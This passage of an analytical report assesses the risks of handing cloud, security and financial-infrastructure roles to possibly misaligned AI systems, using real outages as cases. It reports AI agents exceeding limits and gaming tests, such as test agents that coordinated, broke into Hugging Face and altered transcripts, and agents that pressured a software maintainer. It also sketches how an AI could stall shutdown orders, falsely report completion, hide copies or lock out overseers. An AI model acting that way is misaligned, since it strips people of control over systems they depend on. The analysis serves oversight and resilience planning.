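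This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes, but some of their internal tools depended on DynamoDB, and they had to get those working again before they could restore the addresses. They had restored them by 2:25 a.m.

AWS's control plane keeps a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that it must renew every few minutes. Many leases expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this second problem. Engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which restored the leases by 5:28 a.m.

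Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working equipment because some new machines had not yet received their network settings. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. According to AWS, the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began.

Although AWS does not describe the Planner or the Enactors as AI, the outage is the best evidence that people can take a cloud function back from failing software. Staff repaired the addresses by hand, then disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until they could fix the flaw. However, these programs did not resist being disabled. AWS also calls automation crucial for keeping hundreds of thousands of DNS entries up to date, so staff probably could not do all that work by hand for long.

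### What cloud firms let AI agents do

Cloud firms have promoted AI agents mainly as tools for finding faults. In May 2025 Microsoft introduced Azure SRE Agent, which investigates problems and can carry out some repairs. That December AWS announced DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents and recommends fixes. Both products work on customers' applications, and the companies have disclosed much less about what agents are allowed to change in the underlying cloud infrastructure.

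Microsoft plans to use more AI agents on its own systems. After the November outage, it set a target of resolving worldwide incidents within an hour, and it intends to have agents help engineers diagnose faults, according to Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*. An agent that could make sense of 11,000 messages would be valuable. It would also have influence like that of an alarm-sorting system in a power grid's control room, because engineers in a hurry would look first where it told them to.

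Deploying fixes within an hour could also weaken human review. A senior Microsoft executive complained that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach every server, and he wants the most urgent security fixes deployed worldwide within an hour of detection. Slow deployment leaves flaws open to attackers, but it also gives staff time to notice a bad change before it reaches everyone. That time isn't always enough, since the July defect went through weeks of gradual deployment without causing any visible trouble.

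Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what caused an AWS outage in December 2025. The newspaper, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a service went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any other tool or a manual command could have done the same. It added that the outage affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, lists Amazon among companies where an AI agent "malfunctioned or was used recklessly", but does not specify which happened at Amazon.

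Both accounts may be right, since an agent can choose badly and also have permissions it should not have had. Amazon's explanation doesn't make the role look much safer, because if the damage depended on the permissions, a misaligned agent with the same permissions could have done at least as much damage on purpose.

### Control over the computing that AI runs on

Cloud operators host AI systems as well as hospital records. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on computers belonging to Amazon and Google, among others. If a developer or a government orders a model switched off, the order usually goes through a control plane, which finds the machines running that model and stops them.

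An AI system in charge of the control plane could undermine a shutdown order by delaying it, stopping some copies and leaving others running, or falsely reporting that it had finished. This matters for Karnofsky's argument that people could switch off hostile AI systems because the servers are in a few known places. Knowing where the servers are is less useful if the only record of what runs on them comes from one of the AI systems under suspicion.

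The AWS outage shows that the normal way of stopping a program can fail while the program keeps running. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. But once a server's lease had expired, the control plane had to get a new one before it could change the state of the machines on that server, so a normal order to stop them would have had to wait.

An AI system that allocates servers could also divert some to copies of itself or to other AI systems, while every paying customer received normal service. Operators measure use for billing, but some of the measurements come from the same management software that the AI system uses to allocate servers. An electricity meter that the AI system can't alter would provide an independent check. It would probably reveal hidden training of a large model, which takes a great deal of power, but it might not reveal a few extra copies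 of an existing model.

An AI system that shut down a whole region might stop its own copies, but it could still cut off particular customers, such as a regulator or a company investigating it.

### Cutting the power

The operator's staff can shut down a data centre without using the control plane. They can enter the building, disconnect the network cables and cut the power, including the backup generators. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI system could keep control of a cloud indefinitely, and it is strongest when the system is known to be running in one place.

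Reaching the machines in person can still take time. In October 2021, a mistaken command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. Engineers had to go to the sites, and the company later explained that the buildings are designed to be hard to enter and that the equipment inside is hard to modify even with physical access. An AI system that also managed the door locks could delay engineers further, though a guard with a key or a crew with cutting tools would eventually get in.

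Disruption to other customers may be a bigger obstacle to a shutdown. A data centre that runs AI systems may also host hospital records and payroll software. Managers would hesitate to stop all of it on a suspicion, and a misaligned system would benefit from the delay. The problem is smaller where AI runs in dedicated buildings on specialised chips, as much of the largest-scale work does, because operators can shut those buildings down without affecting other customers.

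Cutting the power in one building also does not stop copies running elsewhere. If the same model runs on several companies' clouds in several countries, the companies all have to act at around the same time, and each needs a trustworthy list of where the copies are. Operators could prepare by keeping such a list outside the control plane and practising a shutdown that does not rely on the control plane.

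### Changing provider

The cloud market is concentrated. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took about 63 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Office software is even more concentrated. Microsoft's share of global revenue from office suites is 60 to 70 per cent, a figure that The Indian Express attributes to the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator.

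The CMA found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers changed provider each year. Customers who switch may have to pay to transfer their data, rewrite software that relies on one company's services and retrain their staff. Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, providers may ask for up to two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days, but they can take up to seven months if a faster move is not technically feasible.

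No organisation could change provider during a day-long outage, but preparing in advance helps. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, though the data was not fully up to date. A copy with a different company would protect better against a misaligned system that ran the whole of AWS, but it costs more and needs regular testing. If every customer of a large provider tried to leave at once, its rivals would probably not have enough spare servers.

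### Rules for critical technology suppliers

British and EU financial regulators supervise some cloud providers directly. In July 2026 the British government designated parts of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle as "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the country's financial stability. These companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Regulators can also demand information from them and make rules for them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets up a similar regime, under which authorities had designated 19 providers by July 2026, as National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) reports.

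The British rules cover only the services these companies provide to financial firms, so they don't directly protect a hospital or a court. Banks are still responsible for managing their own suppliers. Microsoft had been under the rules for four months when its November outage began, which is too short a time to judge whether they work.

The regimes aim mainly to keep services running, so an AI system that controlled a cloud without disrupting any service could pass many resilience tests. Regulators could use their powers to demand information to find out which AI agents can change the control plane, and whether staff can shut down AI systems without using it. The UK Treasury decides which suppliers the British rules cover, and it may add more. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) notes that a parliamentary committee thinks the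 government may need to designate specific AI firms.

### Rating the cloud role

The ratings below are judgements. The two outages support the ratings for denial, but no known incident has tested the ratings for shutting down AI systems.

| Version of the role | Reach | Speed of effect | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses faults for engineers | High during an outage, slight otherwise | Minutes to hours, because people must act on its advice | Good while engineers can still read the data themselves |
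| Writes or approves software changes | Very high: one change can reach every region | Nothing visible for weeks or months, then minutes to hours | Fair: staff can review changes, but old ones are slow to find and undo |
| Runs the control plane | Very high: thousands of organisations and many other services | Minutes, faster than customers can respond | Fair: engineers may restore service within a day if their own tools work; customers need months to leave |
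| Allocates AI computing and carries out shutdown orders | Every AI system on that cloud, and everyone those systems affect | Immediate if it ignores an order; months if it diverts servers | Good where staff can cut power to known AI buildings; poor where copies are spread across several clouds |

The power to shut down AI systems is one of the most dangerous cloud permissions to give an AI system, and also one of the easiest to withhold. An operator can lower the rating for shutdown orders by assigning the job to people, or to simple software that no AI system can alter. Running the control plane without automation would be far harder, because the work is too large and too fast for people.

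## Cybersecurity and identity management

An order to stop a program in a cloud works only if the cloud's management software recognises the sender as authorised. Most large organisations check this through an identity system, which controls who can access each program and what they can do there. They also run security software to monitor for intruders who get past it. Both need privileged access, so an AI system that runs either one starts with permissions that an intruder might spend months trying to obtain.

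### How one login service opens many doors

Suppose a furniture maker has 2,000 employees and separate computer systems for payroll, the factory and email. To spare employees from remembering three passwords, the company buys one login service and sets all three systems to trust it. When an employee logs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass that identifies her, and signs it with a secret code called a signing key. The payroll system checks the signature and lets her in without receiving her password.

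Suppose a company uses one login service for its payroll, factory controls and email, and puts an AI system in charge of creating accounts, resetting passwords and assigning rights. The AI system has no permission to pay anyone or operate machinery. But it can give an account the payroll manager's rights, and the payroll system will accept that account. It can do the same for the factory controls and the chief executive's email. If the company later connects its door locks to the login service, the AI system will be able to grant access to those too.

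A misaligned AI system that manages accounts could also cancel those of the few people with the authority to overrule it, who would find out when they tried to log in to stop it.

Security software usually runs as a small program on each computer. This program can read files, stop other programs and isolate the computer from the network, because it may have to find an intruder anywhere and act within minutes. The supplier updates it often to detect new threats. One supplier may serve thousands of organisations, so its updates can reach far more machines than one company's login service controls.

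### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that repeatedly crashed the Windows computers that installed it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft put at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024), Microsoft attributed the large effect to the many critical services run by CrowdStrike's customers.

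The outage disrupted airlines, banks, trains and broadcasters. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that day that some US hospitals noticed little, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or sent patients elsewhere. The loss of local emergency call centres also affected hospitals. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later estimated that the outage had interrupted digital services at 759 US hospitals. More than a fifth of the interruptions they observed involved services that patients use directly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The median interruption lasted about five hours. CrowdStrike disputed the study, saying the researchers had not confirmed that the affected hospitals ran its software.

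Withdrawing the update did not repair the affected machines, because they could not start and so could not download a correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to fix each one by hand unless they could automate the work. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July that more than 97 per cent of its Windows software was running again. In *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, Foley (2024) expected the rest of the clean-up to take weeks or even months.

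This was an accident, and the company that caused it worked hard to undo it. A misaligned AI system with authority over the same updates might cause an outage deliberately and might not try to undo it. Customers can protect themselves by delaying updates. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* notes that the software keeps working if a customer pauses updates but becomes less effective over time. Another precaution is to give security products less power. In November 2024 Microsoft announced changes that would let them run outside the core of Windows, where a fault is less likely to crash the whole computer.

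### The stolen signing key of 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group, which investigators link to the Chinese government, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government had set up to investigate serious incidents, published the main public account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

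The intruders had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, the key could open essentially any Exchange Online account. An AI system that issues credentials for a provider of this size would have similar power without having to steal a key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft on 15 June, because its staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. It had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft the next day. Most other victims could not have discovered the intrusion themselves, and only Microsoft could identify who they were.

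Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June. It thinks the cancellation worked because the group almost immediately began trying other ways back into the same mailboxes. But Microsoft examined 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key and, nine months later, still did not know which was right. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

Microsoft had planned to retire this key in 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a major cloud outage linked to the process. An operator that suspects its AI system of misusing keys would face the same risk, because replacing them all quickly could lock out legitimate users.

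### SolarWinds and the time it takes to be sure

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had entered its network through SolarWinds software, which organisations use to manage their networks. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers had installed an update the intruders had tampered with. The White House later said the intruders went on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The first tampered update had gone out in March, so some intrusions may have lasted about nine months.

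CISA ordered US federal agencies to disconnect the affected software at once. But the intruders had had time to set up other ways in, so disconnecting it did not necessarily remove them. Because the intruders might also be reading staff email, CISA advised staff to discuss the response through other channels. In March 2021 its acting director, Brandon Wales, estimated that the government would need between a year and 18 months to recover fully. In May, CISA warned the worst-affected agencies that they might have to cut their networks off from the internet for three to five days to remove the intruders.

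The Ukrainian crews who restored electricity after the 2015 cyberattack could tell whether they had succeeded by checking whether the lights were on. The agencies breached in the SolarWinds case had no similar way to tell whether the intruders were gone, because their systems had worked normally during the intrusion.

### What security AI may do without asking

Security teams receive more alerts than they can read, and sorting them is one of the main jobs they give to AI. In February 2025 CrowdStrike introduced an AI system that sorts alerts and can close those it considers false alarms. The company says the system's decisions match those of its human experts more than 98 per cent of the time. Even at that rate, a firm with 10,000 alerts a month could have up to 200 wrong decisions. A misaligned system could also match the experts that often while hiding an important alert.

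Some products act without waiting for approval. Microsoft's Defender software can isolate a computer or disable a user's account when it detects an attack under way. Staff can reverse these actions afterwards and exempt chosen accounts in advance. The feature relies on machine learning and predates the current generation of agents. In March 2025 Microsoft announced agents that use language models, including one that looks for gaps in a company's login rules and recommends changes.

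Speed is the main argument for letting software act alone. Intruders can spread through a network in minutes, often at night or at a weekend, and an engineer may need longer than that to wake up and log in. OpenAI wants to go further and is working towards procedures that would shut down its own most dangerous AI activity without human involvement. It adopted that goal after its agents broke into another company.

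### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. It asked each agent to find and use a weakness in a practice program, and meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the test. Some of these were impossible.

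About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models.

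OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to look up solutions. Wijk and his colleagues think most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and several of its credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and data, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

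On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

One OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related fault on 5 July did not know how significant this was. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that the agents had been probing Hugging Face by 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack*.

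### The UK institute's 122 test runs

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. In 122 runs across seven models, it had asked agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which an agent took unapproved actions on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

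In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI was much quicker than OpenAI, but it relied on general security monitoring to detect the problem because it had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

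AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their developers' filters. A mistake in some of the instructions also led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to succeed within them. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it warns against using so few cases to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

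### Warnings or negligence

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and thinks it might be the last such warning. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. The incidents show that the behaviour is not confined to one company, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many times the agents behaved well.

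Other experts blame the people who ran the tests. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra says the agents did what their training rewarded and that OpenAI's containment was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face break-in negligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agent was working on its task and not trying to break things.

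OpenAI's findings considerably support this view. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The monitoring OpenAI already used elsewhere, but not on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in, but negligence doesn't fully explain the agents' choices. Some recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. One hesitated, then treated another agent's instruction to go ahead as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during training.

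The agents were trying to get a passing score, and none of this shows a lasting hostility to people. But their developers did not intend them to attack another company to get one, and hundreds of agents with separate tasks ended up working on a shared plan that no person had given them. This makes it harder to assume that copies of a model will stay independent just because their owners gave them different tasks.

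Containment is also a poor remedy for an AI system with a security role, because the system needs access to the machines it protects and can't be kept away from them like a test agent in a laboratory. If AI companies failed to notice what their own agents were doing, a hospital that buys a security product is unlikely to do better.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this is unlikely soon because the best models need huge data centres, so few places could run them. That is a good reason to doubt that agents will spread freely across the internet. It is less reassuring about agents that already hold privileged accounts, because they can act on distant machines while the model stays where it is.

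### Removing a defender

A company can switch off a suspect AI defender in minutes, but confirming that it left nothing behind is much harder. This is because staff would normally check the list of accounts, the activity logs and the security alerts, and the AI system may have managed all three.

Suppose the system secretly created 20 accounts, and reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the reviewers have about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of finding all 20. Raising the chance for each account to 99 per cent raises the chance of finding them all to about 82 per cent. A single missed account might let the system, or another copy of it, back in.

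The records themselves may be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The three researchers also could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they gave much of the reading to AI systems, which were often unreliable.

An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's alerts had helped to detect the intrusion, and the company wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters on the first commercial models it tried blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready. This is sensible for defenders, but freely available models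 also help attackers. Amodei argues that they may sometimes help attackers more, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

While the AI defender is off, the company is also more exposed to ordinary criminals. During a correlated defection, the company would have to weaken its defences just when other AI systems might be attacking, so managers would have good reasons to hesitate to turn it off.

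Several precautions make removal easier:

- Separate administrators can hold emergency accounts that do not depend on the main login service and that the AI system has no permission to disable. These let people regain control quickly, but do not tell them what the system changed.
- Offline backups preserve a version of the accounts and settings that the AI system cannot alter, and even one surviving copy can matter, as it did when the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in 2017. But if the system had been misbehaving for nine months, the company would need a backup from before that, and would then have to redo nine months of legitimate changes.
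- A rival security product can notice what the first one misses or conceals, much as the State Department's own alert did in 2023. It brings risks too, because it may also have deep access and its AI may share the first one's errors. Letting the second product read the logs but change nothing avoids much of the added danger.

These precautions work best together. Staff can get in with the emergency accounts, compare the current settings with the backup, and use the second product to help check whether anything is still active. A large bank can afford all of this, but many hospitals and small councils can't, which is also why they often rely on an outside supplier.

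### How the security role rates

The CrowdStrike and signing-key cases support the estimates of reach in the table, and SolarWinds supports the low rating for replacing a login manager. None of these cases involved a misaligned AI system, so the table relies on the assumption that such a system could do at least as much damage with the same permissions.

| Version of the role | Reach | Speed of effect | Replaceability |
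|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts alerts | One organisation, or thousands if a supplier runs it | Nothing visible until an intrusion, then minutes to hours | Fair: people can sort alerts, but will miss more |
| Isolates computers and disables accounts | A whole organisation, including the staff who would respond | Seconds to minutes | Good with separate emergency accounts; poor without them |
| Issues a supplier's security updates | Very high: millions of computers in many essential services | Minutes | Poor: a correction may be ready quickly, but repairs take days or weeks |
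| Manages logins and signing keys | Very high: every system that trusts the login service | Immediate for denial; weeks or months before anyone notices steering | Very poor: people may need a year or more to be sure they have full control |

Managing logins gives an AI system a route into other roles. An AI system that manages logins for a grid operator could give itself or another system permission to switch power lines, even if the operator had decided never to let AI do this. The same risk exists at telephone carriers and cloud providers. An organisation that keeps AI out of its most dangerous jobs must also keep it from deciding who holds them, for example by requiring two people to approve each new privileged account through a system that the AI cannot change.

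## Payments, clearing and trading

A role that moves money can lead to many other roles, because money buys labour, computing power and influence. For example, an AI system without an administrator's account may be able to pay someone who has one. A role that moves money may also let the system stop other people from moving theirs.

An AI system that handles payments can affect whether wages arrive. One that trades can move prices within seconds, but an exchange can pause trading and cancel some trades.

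### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a bakery in Lyon owes €6,000 to a supplier in Munich that uses a different bank. The owner enters the payment in her banking app. Her bank's software checks the balance, looks for signs of fraud and compares the names with sanctions lists. It then approves the payment, rejects it or holds it for staff to review.

In the next step, clearing, the banks exchange payment details and work out what they owe each other. If the French bank's customers send €50 million to the German bank's customers in a day, and €47 million goes the other way, the French bank needs to pay only the €3 million difference. Settlement is the transfer that pays this debt, often between the banks' accounts at a central bank.

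T2, a system run by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks, settles large and urgent euro payments separately. It settled about 431,000 payments worth €1.93 trillion on an average day in 2025, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). If the paying bank has too little money in its account, the software puts the payment in a queue ordered by priority.

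A settled payment is final. If the bakery paid the wrong supplier, its bank can ask for the money back, but usually needs the recipient's consent or a court order to recover it. Since October 2025, euro area banks have had to let customers send instant payments, which must arrive within 10 seconds. Software has to do almost all the checks on these payments, because no employee could read the details in time.

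A share trade takes longer to become final. When an investor sells 100 shares, her broker's software chooses an exchange, and the exchange's software matches her order with a buyer's. A central counterparty then steps in between the two sides, so that neither loses out if the other goes bankrupt. It demands collateral from brokers to cover this risk. Finally, a securities depository swaps the shares for the money, one business day after the trade in the United States and usually two in Europe.

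| Stage | What software decides | Can people still undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment: instruction | Whether to approve, reject or hold it | Yes, the bank can stop it |
| Payment: clearing and queueing | What each bank owes and which payment goes first | Sometimes, while the payment waits |
| Payment: settlement | Whether the paying bank has enough money | No, someone must send the money back |
| Trade: order | Where and when to send it | Yes, until the exchange matches it |
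| Trade: matching | Who trades with whom, and at what price | Only if the exchange cancels it, usually the same day |
| Trade: clearing | How much collateral each broker must provide | Rarely |
| Trade: settlement | Whether both sides have delivered | No, it takes a new trade |

Clearing can give a misaligned AI system a good deal of leverage, because a system that set collateral demands could put a broker out of business without trading. In January 2021, during heavy trading in shares of the retailer GameStop, the main US clearing house asked the broker Robinhood for about $3 billion in collateral before the market opened. It later cut the demand by more than half, but Robinhood still stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares that day.

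### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software was supposed to fill 212 small customer orders. Instead, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares over 45 minutes, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order penalising the firm.

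Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the software ran. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made over half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30 per cent. Knight had to honour the rest. A group of investors rescued it with $400 million a few days later, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

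The fault came from old code that a technician had left on one of eight servers. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares accumulating soon after trading began. The account holding them had a limit of $2 million, but nothing blocked new orders once it was exceeded. Staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked.

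Knight Capital had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Such a procedure would probably have let staff stop the losses much sooner, because they could have switched the software off without understanding the fault. A misaligned AI system could do the same damage deliberately, but the firm could still disconnect it, and the damage would barely affect other markets.

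### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash spread further because many firms' programs reacted to one another. US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to the regulators' findings quoted by TraderPlanet (2010). The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. It closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

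The main account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), published by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. It focuses on an investment firm that used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster.

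At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return and prices to stabilise. But by then many traders had withdrawn from the market for individual shares, where a second crisis was beginning. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, some for a penny and others for $100,000.

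That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices more than 60 per cent away from those of a few moments earlier. Trades within that threshold stood, so anyone who had sold at half price was left with the loss.

The regulators' report blamed the crash on a firm's attempt to hedge its investments, not on manipulation. Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, though economists still disagree about how much he affected prices that day. If regulators with full trading records could miss his role for years, they might also miss an AI system that moved prices slightly and relied on other trading programs to amplify the change.

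### What circuit breakers can stop

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading after a large price movement. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes the regulators' conclusion that a pause gives people time to reconsider and to reset their programs.

In 2010 the US market-wide circuit breaker required a 10 per cent fall, which the flash crash did not quite reach. Exchanges now pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. A 20 per cent fall closes the market until the next day. A separate rule pauses trading in an individual share for at least five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range.

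These rules would interrupt a group of AI systems that all sold at once. They would do little against a system that traded slowly, moved money to an accomplice or bankrupted its owner without moving prices much. Payments and most currency trading have no common circuit breaker.

Trading pauses can also cause panic. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, and it halted trading on two of the first four trading days. On the second of those days, the market was open for less than half an hour, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt. Regulators suspended the rule that night. A misaligned AI system could deliberately trigger a breaker to keep people from trading.

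### The euro outage of 27 February 2025

On 27 February 2025 a storage fault stopped T2 and its sister system T2S, which settles trades in shares and bonds. T2S failed at 8:07 a.m. and T2 at 10:15, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). Both resumed at about 6 p.m., so T2S was down for nearly 10 hours and T2 for nearly 8, although the ECB's annual report gives these figures the other way round.

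Staff spent most of the repair time on a wrong diagnosis. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that the central banks first blamed the shared database. Switching to the backup site would have copied a database error there, so staff searched through transactions by hand instead. They did not find the hardware fault until the afternoon. The ECB says that a component and the mechanism meant to take over from it had failed together, which the supplier considered unprecedented.

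At 11:30 the central banks opened an emergency channel, where banks had to enter each payment by hand. Only a few dozen payments went through it. Banks put the rest in a queue, and central bank staff worked through the night to clear it. According to ECB figures, payments above €1 million make up 9.2 per cent of T2's traffic, or about 40,000 on an average day, so even a channel reserved for these payments would have been overwhelmed.

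Some money arrived too late for banks to process the next day. More than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly or poor, waited for welfare payments, and many people in Austria waited for salaries and pensions. A Dutch broker said some of his clients had to pay interest on loans they had not received. European regulators decided not to expect penalties for the securities trades that failed to settle, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails* (2025).

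The outage came one day before many public-sector workers, pensioners and welfare recipients were due to be paid. Alistair Milne, a professor of financial economics, told Reuters that if it had continued into payday, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers before the money arrived. A software update caused T2 to fail twice more in the summer of 2026. The second of these failures lasted less than an hour, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*.

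When payments stopped in 2025, everyone knew it, and the central banks still had accurate records. A misaligned AI system that ran settlement could instead falsify some of the records, and staff would have to identify the wrong balances before restarting anything. The mistaken search for a database error in 2025 suggests this would be slow.

### Ireland without banks

A pay dispute closed Ireland's main banks from 1 May to 17 November 1970, which cut people off from most of the money in their accounts. *Money in an Economy without Banks*, a 1978 paper by the economist Antoin Murphy, describes what happened.

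People kept writing cheques, although nobody could cash them at a bank. A shopkeeper who accepted a customer's cheque might use it to pay a supplier, who then passed it on. Whoever held the cheque was lending money to its signer without being able to check the signer's balance. Murphy argued that this worked because Ireland had more than 20,000 shops and pubs, whose owners knew their customers well enough to judge who would pay. By the time the banks reopened, people had written about £5 billion in uncleared cheques, which the banks took about three months to clear.

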